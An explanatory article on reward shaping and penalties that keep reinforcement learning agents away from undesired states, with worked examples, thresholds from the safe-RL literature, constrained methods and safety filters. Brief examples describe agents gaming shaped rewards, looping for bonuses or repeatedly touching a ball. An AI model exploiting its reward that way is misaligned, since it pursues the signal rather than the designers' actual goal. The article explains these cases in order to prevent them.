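# Reward shaping around undesired states in reinforcement learning

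## What it means to shape rewards around an undesired state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Reward shaping means adding rewards to those that define the task, to guide the agent along the way. Designers mostly use it to draw an agent towards a goal, but they can also use it to keep an agent away from an undesired state, which is one they want it to enter rarely or never. To do this, they add rewards that fall as the agent gets closer to that state. This creates a negative reward gradient, where "gradient" means a slope in the everyday sense, not the gradients used to update neural networks.

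The term "shaping" comes from animal training. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in 1943 by rewarding closer and closer approximations by hand, and the word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the idea from Skinner's work on conditioning, through the training of physical robots in the 1990s, to the extra reward term that programmers use now.

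Whether a slope around an undesired state only speeds up learning or also changes the agent's final behaviour depends on how the designer adds it. A problem small enough to solve by hand can show the difference.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each move. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. Searching on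 a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. Giving a single negative reward when an outcome happens is about the simplest way to discourage it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

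The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.81 as much as an equal reward two steps earlier. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of rewards, which is safe to use when every episode ends. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

To find such a policy, many methods estimate action values, or Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally from then on. An agent that knew all the Q-values would only have to pick the largest one in each state. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the update

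Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, made of the reward just received and the best value currently on record for the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the update closes. While it learns, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one, so that it goes on finding out about the others.

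### A robot with two routes

A robot has to get from a start cell to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 20, and there is no discounting. The long route is safe and takes 8 steps, so its return is 20 − 8 = 12.

The short route takes 4 steps and leads through three cells, A, B and C. Cells A and B lie beside a pit. Each time the robot steps from A or B, it slips into the pit with probability 0.05. A slip ends the episode, and the robot loses the usual 1 for the step plus a terminal penalty P > 0. An attempt at the short route can therefore end with a slip from A, a slip from B, or the robot completing the route.

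| Outcome | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| Slips from A, on the second step | 0.05 | −2 − P |
| Slips from B, on the third step | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | −3 − P |

Weighting each return by its probability gives the expected return of the short route:

0.9025 × 16 − 0.05 × (2 + P) − 0.0475 × (3 + P) = 14.1975 − 0.0975P

The chance of a fall is 0.05 + 0.0475 = 0.0975, or 9.75%, whatever the value of P. With P = 0, the short route has an expected return of 14.1975 and the long one has 12, so a robot that maximises its expected return will take the short route past the pit and fall in on roughly one trip in ten. If P is large enough, the long route has the higher expected return.

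### Why a penalty at the pit alone teaches slowly

The robot knows none of these numbers when it starts. Suppose the designer has chosen a P large enough to make the long route better, but has added no shaping rewards around the pit. Q-learning will still find the right route eventually. Sutton and Barto give two conditions for convergence. The learning rate has to meet certain technical requirements, and the agent has to keep trying every action in every state. Meeting the second condition leads to falls, because the robot has to keep trying the steps from A and B that cause them.

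Before its first fall, the robot has no information about P. A successful crossing returns 16 whether P is 10 or 10,000, so the early evidence favors the short route. The first fall comes after about ten attempts on average (1/0.0975 is 10.3), and there is a 36% chance of no fall in the first ten.

The effect of the penalty then has to travel back to the start, the only place where the robot can still choose the other route. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fall from B leaves the value of stepping on from B 0.1P lower than it would be without the penalty, and changes no other value. On the next attempt, the robot steps from A to B, and the lower value at B reduces the value at A by at most 0.01P. The change reaches the start on the attempt after that, where it is at most 0.001P. A penalty of 100 has by then changed the estimate at the start by at most 0.1. This effect grows as the robot falls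 more times.

Better algorithms can spread the effect of a reward back to earlier actions in fewer episodes. Sutton and Barto show a grid in which an agent finds a reward at the end of a winding path. A one-step method strengthens only the last action before the reward, while a ten-step method strengthens the last ten. In a maze experiment, they also let the agent rehearse remembered moves between real ones. It needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance without rehearsal, about five with five rehearsed moves per real move, and only three with fifty. If this slow spread is the designer's only problem, changing the algorithm might work better than changing the reward. But an agent cannot rehearse a fall it has never had, so with these methods alone it must still fall once before it can learn to avoid falling.

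The same penalty can also lead to different behavior under different learning methods, as the textbook's cliff-walking task shows. An agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, receiving a reward of −1 per step and −100 for stepping off, which also sends it back to the start. It takes a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, but the agent keeps falling because of its random actions. Sarsa, a related method that accounts for those random actions when it estimates an action's value, settles on a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Because the falls come from exploration, both methods end up on the edge path if exploration gradually stops, and that path is then safe. The robot beside the pit would still be at risk after it stopped exploring, because its slips come from the environment.

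### True reward and shaping reward

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so the agent rarely gets feedback, good or bad. The penalty at the pit is also sparse, and shaping is a common remedy. The designer keeps the true reward R, which defines what the agent should achieve, and adds a shaping reward F. As Bahrpeyma describes it, the agent trains on R + F but is evaluated on R alone. In the two-route example, the step costs, the 20 at the goal and the penalty P are all part of the true reward, while anything the designer adds for standing near the pit is shaping.

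A reasonable argument against shaping rewards this way comes from Sutton and Barto, who hold that a reward should specify what an agent should achieve, never how. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Similarly, Murphy (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a soccer-playing agent given a small extra reward for touching the ball might learn to keep touching it and letting go. Sutton and Barto would rather put a designer's hints into the starting policy or the starting value estimates.

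Shaping is useful because it gives the agent information from the first step. The teaching notes *Reward shaping* work through a small grid with one square worth +1 and another worth −1, in which the shaping reward depends on the distance to the +1 square. All Q-values start at zero. After one update from a square in the top row, a move towards the goal has a value of 0.012 and a move away from it −0.024, before the agent has received any true reward. The notes also point out that this shaping reward ignores the −1 square. That flaw is important for undesired states, because the shaping reward does not warn the agent when its path runs beside one.

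### Two ways to add the slope

The simplest warning slope for the robot has one height at A and B and a greater height everywhere else. There are two ways to turn this slope into rewards.

A direct penalty subtracts reward for every step the agent spends near the undesired state. Here the robot might lose an extra 1 for each step it takes from A or B.

A potential difference starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number for how promising or dangerous it is, and rewards the change in that number:

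F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let Φ be −1 at A and B and 0 everywhere else. The robot then loses 1 when it moves next to the pit and gets 1 back when it leaves. The rewards for a successful crossing are as follows.

| Step | True reward | Direct penalty | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| A to B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to C | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| C to goal | +19 | 0 | 0 |
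| Total | 16 | −2 | 0 |

Both versions signal the danger on the robot's first trip, even if it doesn't fall. The potential difference affects the values at the start immediately. If all estimates begin at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, a first step towards A lowers the short route's value at the start to −0.2, while a first step along the long route lowers that route's value to −0.1. The direct penalty lowers the values at A and B first, and affects the value at the start one trip later.

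The two versions diverge as learning continues. The direct penalty lowers the total reward for the short route, so even a fully trained robot still takes it into account. In the potential-based version, a later reward spreads back through the value estimates just as the warning did, and eventually cancels it. This holds even for a robot that slips into the pit. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in tasks with finite episodes, every terminal state must have a potential of zero, and the pit is a terminal state. The step into the pit therefore raises the potential from −1 to 0 and gives the robot a shaping reward of 1. Rewarding the fall looks perverse, but it keeps the total shaping reward at zero.

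The same cancellation stops the agent from gaining reward by going in loops. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) uses a row of states leading to a goal worth 100, with a reward of −1 per step. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward indefinitely by repeating the two steps without ever reaching the goal. If the 3 is instead a difference of potentials, the step back subtracts it, and the two steps together earn −2, as they did before shaping.

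Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance. Rewards without this form have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its own machine-written rewards lack the guarantee, and that even a bonus given only once can change which policy is optimal. The direct penalty is therefore riskier than the potential difference, but only the direct penalty can correct a true reward that penalizes the pit too little. If P is 0, a robot with the potential difference may try the long route for a while, but it will go back to walking past the pit once it has learned the values properly.

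## How large the penalty at the undesired state must be, and when no penalty will do

In the two-route example, the long route returns 12 and the short route returns 14.1975 − 0.0975P on average, where P is the penalty. The two are equal when P is 2.1975/0.0975, or about 22.5. With a smaller penalty, a fully trained robot takes the short route past the pit, and with a larger one it takes the long route.

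In this fraction, 2.1975 is the extra return from the short route when a fall carries no penalty, and 0.0975 is the extra chance of a fall. So the penalty must be larger when the extra return is larger or the extra risk is smaller. If the robot slipped on 0.5% of its steps beside the pit instead of 5%, the threshold would be about 380. At 0.05%, it would be about 4,000. A designer who bases the penalty on how bad a fall would be can easily miss this, because a fall is equally bad in all three cases.

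Above the threshold, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the optimal policy. The long route never leads into the pit, so it returns 12 whether P is 23 or 23,000.

### A threshold for other problems

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite threshold exists in a wide class of problems. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The failure set contains the undesired states, and the viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid them forever. In any other state, called unviable, the agent cannot prevent failure, even if it has not failed yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not reached a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time.

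The proof also requires that, from any unviable state, the agent must fail within some fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. Otherwise it could delay failure for so long that discounting would shrink any penalty to almost nothing.

Under these assumptions, every optimal policy avoids failure if the penalty P is larger than

P* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

- R is the highest reward available in any unviable state. The fraction after it adds up T + 1 such rewards with discounting, so the first term is the most that the agent could collect on its way to failure.
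- r_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the viability kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside it.
- V_min is the return from the worst-placed viable state if the agent does as well as it can without ever failing.
- Dividing by γ^T makes up for the delay, since the penalty may arrive T steps late and discounting reduces it by that factor.

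The formula comes from comparing the best way of leaving the kernel with the worst way of staying in it. An agent that leaves gets at most r_out, then the rewards on the way to failure, then the discounted penalty. An agent that stays gets at least r_in + γV_min. P* is the penalty at which these are equal, so above it leaving is always worse. If the penalty is raised further, the best safe policy remains optimal, because policies that stay in the kernel never receive the penalty and their returns don't change.

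Suppose that γ is 0.9, every unsafe move earns 1 and every safe move earns 0. If failure always follows within 3 steps, P* is (3.439 + 1.111)/0.729, or about 6.2. If failure can take up to 20 steps, P* is about 82. A penalty smaller than P* may also be enough, because the best way of leaving and the worst way of staying usually start from different states.

V_min is hard to know in advance. Thomas and colleagues derive a cruder formula that needs only the range of the rewards, from r_min to r_max, and a number of steps H within which failure must follow. They charge the agent C on every step after a failure, for ever, and show that it is enough to have

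C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

In their experiments, γ is 0.99 and H is 10. If the rewards lay between 0 and 1, C would have to exceed about 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure.

### A robot on a shelf

The delay before failure can matter more than anything else in the formula. Massiani, Heim and colleagues show this with a robot that drives along a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2. Time is continuous, and a reward that arrives t time units later is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ makes the robot more far-sighted. The robot receives −1 per time unit on the shelf and 0 once it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per time unit as it falls, until it hits the ground and breaks. Without a penalty, this reward favors driving off.

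Suppose τ = 1 and a robot is at the edge. Driving to the far end takes 5 time units and has a return of −0.993. If the fall takes 1 time unit, falling earns 0.632, and a penalty of P at the bottom counts for 0.368P. Falling is worse than driving only if 0.632 − 0.368P is below −0.993, so P must exceed about 4.4. If the fall takes 3 time units, it earns 0.950 and the penalty counts for only 0.0498P, so P must exceed about 39. If it takes 5 time units, P must exceed about 295.

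As the robot becomes more far-sighted, the penalty it needs first falls and then rises. With a fall lasting 1 time unit, the threshold is about 59 for τ = 0.2 and 4.4 for τ = 1. It rises to 5.4 at τ = 10 because the robot gives more weight to the reward it loses on the long drive to the far end.

A better remedy for the delay is to penalize the earliest event that makes failure certain. If the designer penalized the robot when it left the edge rather than when it landed, the threshold would drop from 4.4 to about 1.6 for a fall of 1 time unit, and from 39 to about 1.9 for a fall of 3.

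### How the other rewards change the threshold

The same paper simulates a satellite that must stay at a distance of 10 from a planet. The state is its distance and its speed towards or away from the planet, and the only control is a weak thruster. The satellite fails if its distance drops to 1, where it crashes, or rises to 15, where it loses radio contact. The discount factor is 0.6, so a penalty five steps away counts for 8% of its size. The researchers computed the optimal values on a fine grid under several task rewards, and looked for the smallest whole-number penalty that made every optimal policy safe.

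| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 for resting at distance 10, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 for being between distances 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for high speed, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

With the sparse reward for resting at distance 10, safety and success hardly conflict, because the satellite can reach the target from every viable state and gets no reward from an unviable one. The reward for being near distance 10 ignores speed, so the satellite also receives it outside the viability kernel, when it is passing through too fast to avoid failure. The penalty has to outweigh that reward. Negative rewards for speed and thrust create a problem inside the kernel. In some viable states, the satellite must take large negative rewards to stay safe, which makes failing comparatively less bad.

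A slope around an undesired state can raise the penalty needed at that state itself if it directly penalizes states from which the agent can still escape, because those penalties are negative rewards inside the viability kernel. Suppose that in the two-route example the slope is so wide that the long route, which spends more steps inside it, loses 3 more than the short route does. The threshold then rises from 22.5 to 5.1975/0.0975, or about 53. A penalty of P = 30 at the pit, which was enough without the slope, would no longer keep the robot off the short route.

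Negative rewards in unviable states cannot do this, because the agent collects them only when it is already certain to fail. Positive rewards in viable states are also harmless to safety, and can lower the threshold. A common example is the "alive bonus" that many simulated walking robots receive for each step they stay upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks because it already served partly as a safety penalty. These rules are hard to apply because designers rarely know exactly where the viability kernel ends. A reward slope made of potential differences avoids the problem, since it leaves the optimal policy, and therefore the threshold, unchanged.

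If the penalty is large enough, the designer can also use the values to find the kernel's boundary. Under the satellite's sparse reward, the viable states are exactly those with a value of at least 0. When the reward includes costs for speed and thrust, the cut-off lies between −4.54 and −4.53, which is hard to guess. A cut-off of 0 would then identify only part of the kernel, and the satellite might not be able to stay within that part.

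### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem does not cover the two-route example because the environment is not deterministic. Cells A and B put the robot at risk of failure but do not make it certain. A finite threshold still exists because one route carries no risk. Massiani, Heim and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if the designer replaces the viability kernel with the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. If no such states exist, they expect a penalty to make the policy worse at its task.

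The assumption that time to failure is bounded also breaks down in many smooth models of motion, where an agent just outside the kernel can drift towards failure with no upper limit on the time it takes. The researchers argue that this is often a flaw in the model rather than a fact about the world. They give the example of honeybees, which slow down so steadily before landing that in the model they never touch down, though in practice their legs reach the surface first.

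A third limit is more serious for current systems, which mostly estimate values with neural networks. The proof relies on exact values, which let a large penalty lower the values of unviable states without changing those of viable states. A network's estimates share parameters, so changing one affects others. The 2021 paper left open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) warn in *Viability of Future Actions* that very large penalties can also make training with such approximations numerically unstable. So although any penalty above the threshold is equally good in theory, a designer has a practical reason not to go far above it.

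The 2025 paper also covers agents that act partly at random. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and other popular algorithms maximize the return plus α times the policy's entropy, where α is called the temperature. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The optimal policy for this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty can make such a policy completely safe.

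We can estimate the size of the effect at the start of the two-route example if we ignore the entropy available later on. With P = 50, the short route has an expected return of about 9.3 and the long route 12. The robot takes the short route on about 6% of trips at a temperature of 1 and about 37% at a temperature of 5. Raising P to 100 at that higher temperature reduces the share to 18%.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove two weaker guarantees for deterministic environments. First, for any temperature, a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer wants. Second, above some finite penalty, the most probable action in every state is safe. The agent is then safe if it always takes that action after training, as many deployed agents do. Both penalties have to grow with the temperature.

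In return, randomness gives the agent a safety margin. Fewer actions are safe near the edge of the viability kernel, so a policy that avoids failure can collect less entropy there and tends to stay away. The researchers tested this on a simulated pendulum whose reward drew it towards a lean of 40 degrees, too far for its motor to recover from, with a penalty of 90 for leaning beyond 90 degrees. They trained it without disturbances and then added random noise to its actions. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood more noise. In the same test on a one-legged hopping robot, with a penalty of 500, higher temperatures again made the robot more robust, but it hopped more slowly and in some runs stood still.

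### Rare accidents

When accidents are very rare, a penalty that is large enough in theory may be useless for learning. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car learning to overtake. A drive has a return between −1 and 1 if there is no accident, and −P if there is one. Accidents that happen with probability q lower the expected return by qP. If qP is far below 1, a reckless policy can have a higher expected return because it completes more overtakes. To keep the probability of an accident down to q, the designer therefore needs P to be much larger than 1/q. For one accident in a billion drives, P must be well above a billion.

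A penalty this large makes the returns extremely noisy. Their variance is roughly qP², where q is the probability of an accident on a drive and P is the penalty. With q at one in a billion and P at ten billion, the variance is 10¹¹ and the standard deviation is over 300,000, while the returns of ordinary drives differ by at most 2. The paper uses policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in a direction estimated from sampled returns, and noise on this scale overwhelms the estimate. Subtracting a baseline from the returns is a standard remedy, but the baseline is just as hard to estimate. The learner also needs about 1/q drives, on average, to encounter its first accident.

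The two-route example shows the same problem at a smaller scale. Suppose the robot slips on 0.05% of its steps beside the pit, and the designer sets P to 8,000, about twice the threshold. The long route is then better by 4 on average. But the short route's returns have a standard deviation of about 250, so the robot would need about 64,000 trips, including about 64 falls, to estimate their average with a standard error of 1.

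Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety rules of this kind belong outside the learning process. In their design, the learned policy chooses only what they call desires: a target speed, a position in the lanes, and whether to give way to each of the other cars. A separate planner, which does not learn, finds the path that best fits those desires, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to where another car will be. They demonstrated the system on a simulated junction where cars merge from both sides, but did not compare it with other methods.

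Their argument about noise holds whether or not that design is a good one. It is weaker when the designer can choose what the learner sees. For example, if simulated drives start moments before a likely crash, accidents are no longer rare in training.

### Letting the agent work out the penalty

The formulas so far require knowledge of the environment that a designer often lacks. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that the agent can estimate itself in stochastic environments. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an undesired state, even if that minimum is above zero. Their minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe for any task rewards between R_min and R_max.

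They relate it to two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. To find it, take two policies and the state in which their chances of ending safely differ most; C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. Their theorem says that the optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an undesired state is below both R_min and

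−(R_max − R_min) × D/C

In the two-route example, the rewards run from −1 to 19, D is 8 and C is 0.0975, so the formula gives a reward of about −1,640. That is safe for every task with rewards in this range, but it is more than seventy times the penalty this task requires. The 2023 paper also claimed that any milder penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe. This is wrong, because a penalty of 23 is enough to send the robot the long way in the example. A 2024 poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, also titled *ROSARL*, made the weaker claim that the diameter and controllability only give bounds on the minmax penalty. It added that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

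In practice, the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as its penalty whenever it enters an undesired state. This shortcut treats C as 1, which is correct for a deterministic environment where a safe goal is within reach. In the two-route example, the highest value is 19 and the lowest starts at −1, the worst ordinary reward, so the robot would receive −20 for a fall. That corresponds to P = 19, which is slightly too little, and the robot would keep using the short route unless some early falls pulled one of its estimates below about −4.5. The method relies on this kind of correction, in which accidents lower the estimates and so raise the penalty.

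Having the agent estimate the penalty worked reasonably well in the researchers' experiments. One experiment used a small grid with a goal worth 1, a reward of −0.1 per step and a square of lava. A random action replaced the agent's own a quarter of the time. The researchers also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the agent's estimate gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. The agent estimated a larger penalty when the researchers made the grid more random.

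The researchers ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. They added their estimated penalty to a standard algorithm, TRPO, and compared it over ten runs with plain TRPO and with two methods that limit the number of collisions directly. The other three methods earned high returns but kept colliding. TRPO with the penalty failed far less often but earned a lower return, because it took long detours around the hazards.

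In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present the shortcut as a method in its own right, and stress that it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The method applies only to undesired states that end the episode, and it treats all of them as equally bad.

### When the designer tolerates some risk

The discussion so far applies when the designer wants as few failures as possible. Sometimes a small risk of failure is acceptable. A penalty is then the wrong tool, because no penalty will produce exactly that risk.

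Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove this with an example that has one safe state and one failure state. The agent can stay in the safe state and earn nothing, or move to the failure state, earn 1 and then pay the penalty P. The discount factor is 0.1. Let θ be the probability that the agent chooses to fail. After discounting, the reward and the risk are both 0.1θ. If the designer allows a risk of 0.01, the best policy has θ = 0.1.

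The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so its discounted cost is 0.01Pθ, and the agent maximizes

0.1θ − 0.01Pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P)

If P is below 10, the expression is largest at θ = 1, so the agent always fails. If P is above 10, it is largest at θ = 0, so the agent never fails. At P = 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so the agent has no reason to prefer 0.1 and could learn the right policy, a needlessly cautious one, or one that always fails.

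The two-route robot has the same problem. Suppose its owner would accept a fall on up to 2% of trips. The best policy within that limit takes the short route at random on about 20% of trips (0.02/0.0975 ≈ 0.205). Its average return with P = 0 is about 12.45. But a robot that maximizes its expected return always takes the short route if P is below the threshold and never does if P is above it. At the threshold, both routes and every mixture of them have the same expected return.

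The reason is that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a problem with a risk limit may not. The exception is a limit of zero, where the agent must stay inside the viability kernel. This is an ordinary problem with fewer actions, and a large enough penalty solves it.

### Constraints instead of penalties

The usual way to allow a limited amount of risk is a constrained Markov decision process. The designer specifies a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for every fall. The agent maximizes its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d. The designer therefore chooses how many falls are acceptable on average instead of how large the penalty for each fall should be.

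Lagrangian methods are the most common way to solve such problems. They turn the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, and train the agent to maximize

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

While the agent learns, the algorithm searches for the right penalty automatically, raising λ if the cost is over budget and lowering it if the cost is under budget. But the problem from the two-state example remains. With a budget of 2% of trips, λ would rise to about 22.5 while the robot took the short route, and fall again once the robot switched to the long one. The robot might stay within budget on average over its training, yet its policy at any given moment could be to always take the short route. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead changes the policy in small steps and tries to keep each new version within the budget.

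Constrained methods can work poorly when the budget for violations is zero or close to it. In the Safety Gym test of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, agents trained with the two collision-limiting methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, kept colliding even though the budget was zero. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking and running robots, where it earned returns similar to those of several constrained methods, including a Lagrangian one, with far fewer safety violations. However, they combined their penalty with a learned model that predicts a few steps ahead, so the penalty alone may not explain the difference.

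Newer constrained methods seem to have narrowed the gap. *SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) first computes an improved policy that is guaranteed to move closer to the budget, then trains a neural network to copy it. Even the simplest version matched or beat highly tuned constrained methods in difficult environments. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui et al., 2025) trains agents on a fixed set of recorded data and reports high rewards under strict cost budgets. To limit risk during training as well, *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) adds a shield that adjusts the agent's actions so that the expected cost stays bounded from the start. How tight the bound is depends on how accurately the system has learned to predict costs.

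A limit on expected cost still allows an occasional disaster, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They prefer a filter that checks each action and replaces it if it would take the agent out of the states from which it can stay safe. They prove that with a perfect filter, which replaces actions only when necessary, the agent performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

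They tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car that had to drive to a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a walled square in another. One filter looked up a learned estimate of how safe the current state was. The other simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency stop. For comparison, they trained one car with CPO and another with plain SAC, where a violation ended the episode and so the car lost its future rewards. Over five runs per method, the filter with the simulated stop had no violations, and the other filter had fewer than either CPO or SAC. CPO had the most violations on the first task and SAC on the second. Both filtered cars earned at least as much reward as the others.

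The result favors filters where a simulator and a safe fallback are available, though a car that can always brake to a halt is an easy case. It is weaker evidence about penalties, because the SAC car's only penalty was losing the rewards it would have gone on to earn, and nobody had set that loss to exceed a threshold like the ones above.

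## Choosing the slope: direct penalties that grow near the undesired state

A direct penalty that grows as the agent nears an undesired state has the general form

F(s) = −w × f(d)

where d is the distance from state s to the undesired state, f is a function that grows as d shrinks and is usually zero beyond some radius r, and w is the weight. The designer has to decide how to measure d, how large to make r, what shape to give f and how heavy to make w.

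### The threshold for the two-route robot

If the terminal penalty P is 10, below the threshold of 22.5, the short route returns 13.2225 on average and the long route 12, so a fully trained robot still walks past the pit. If the robot also loses c on every step from A or B, the short route's average return falls by (1 + 0.95)c = 1.95c, because the robot always steps from A but steps from B only if it has not already slipped. The long route becomes optimal when 1.95c exceeds the 1.2225 difference between the routes, which happens when c is above about 0.63.

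Each step from A or B carries a 5% chance of a fall, so subtracting c on every such step lowers the robot's average reward as much as raising P by 20c. A c of 0.63 makes up for P being 12.5 too low.

Replacing the penalty for a fall with a small penalty on each risky step makes the returns much less noisy without changing their average. With a 0.05% chance of a slip and P = 8,000, the short route's returns had a standard deviation of about 250. If the designer sets P to 0 and instead subtracts 4 on each step from A or B (0.0005 × 8,000), the average return stays at about 8 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.5. The robot can then learn from a few trips, probably without falling, that the long route is better. However, the designer has to know how likely a fall is from each cell. If they overestimate it, the robot will make detours that the true reward does not justify.

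### Potential fields in robotics

Roboticists put slopes around obstacles long before they trained robots by reinforcement learning. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, described a robot arm moving in an artificial potential field, where the goal attracts the arm and obstacles repel it. The repulsive part of the field is

U = ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ ≤ ρ₀, and 0 otherwise

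Here ρ is the shortest distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the radius of the field and η sets its strength. The force on the robot equals the steepness of the field, η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ², and points away from the obstacle. Both the field and the force grow without limit as the robot approaches the obstacle's surface. Khatib's team demonstrated the method on an industrial arm that used a camera to avoid moving obstacles.

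The method's known weakness is that the forces can cancel out before the robot reaches its goal. Suppose a goal behind a wall pulls the robot straight ahead with a force of 1, and the wall has η = 1 and ρ₀ = 3. The repulsive force reaches 1 at a distance of about 0.89, so the robot stops there, at what is called a local minimum, even if there is a way round the wall. Khatib acknowledged that these occur in cluttered surroundings and suggested that a higher-level planner should choose intermediate goals.

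Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, found further problems with potential fields on a 125 kg robot that moved at up to 0.8 metres per second. Two obstacles, such as the sides of a door frame, could together push the robot away from the gap between them. When the robot drove alongside a wall, a small irregularity could make it oscillate from side to side, and in a narrow corridor it oscillated until it collided. Their analysis showed that heavy, fast robots with slow sensors are the most likely to oscillate. They gave up potential fields for another method.

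A potential-field robot responds only to the slope at its current position, whereas a reinforcement learning agent compares the total penalties along whole routes, so it can learn to go around a wall that would stop the robot. Because penalties add up, the time spent near a hazard also matters. If the designer raises the field by the same amount everywhere, the potential-field robot moves as before because no slope has changed. But a learning agent penalized by that amount at every step has a new reason to end the episode sooner. Crossing a penalized area at half the speed doubles the total penalty. Halving the length of a time step also doubles it, even with the same path and speed, so the designer has to halve the penalty weight to compensate.

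### Distance and radius

Straight-line distance is the easiest to compute, but it can be misleading. A pit on the other side of a wall may be one metre away in a straight line but thirty steps away around the wall. Counting steps avoids this problem but requires a map. Khatib's earliest version instead evaluated the equation for the obstacle's surface at the robot's position, which was fast to compute. For asymmetric obstacles, however, the same value could correspond to very different distances on different sides, so he switched to the shortest distance to the obstacle.

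None of these measures accounts for speed. A robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, and 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If the penalty's radius is 1 metre, the faster robot is already certain to crash when it enters it. Khatib therefore chose the radius according to the arm's speed and its ability to slow down. Another option is to measure the time to impact, the distance divided by the closing speed. A robot 2 metres from a wall has 4 seconds at 0.5 metres per second and 1 second at 2 metres per second. A stationary robot has unlimited time, though, so this measure does not discourage it from stopping at the edge of a pit.

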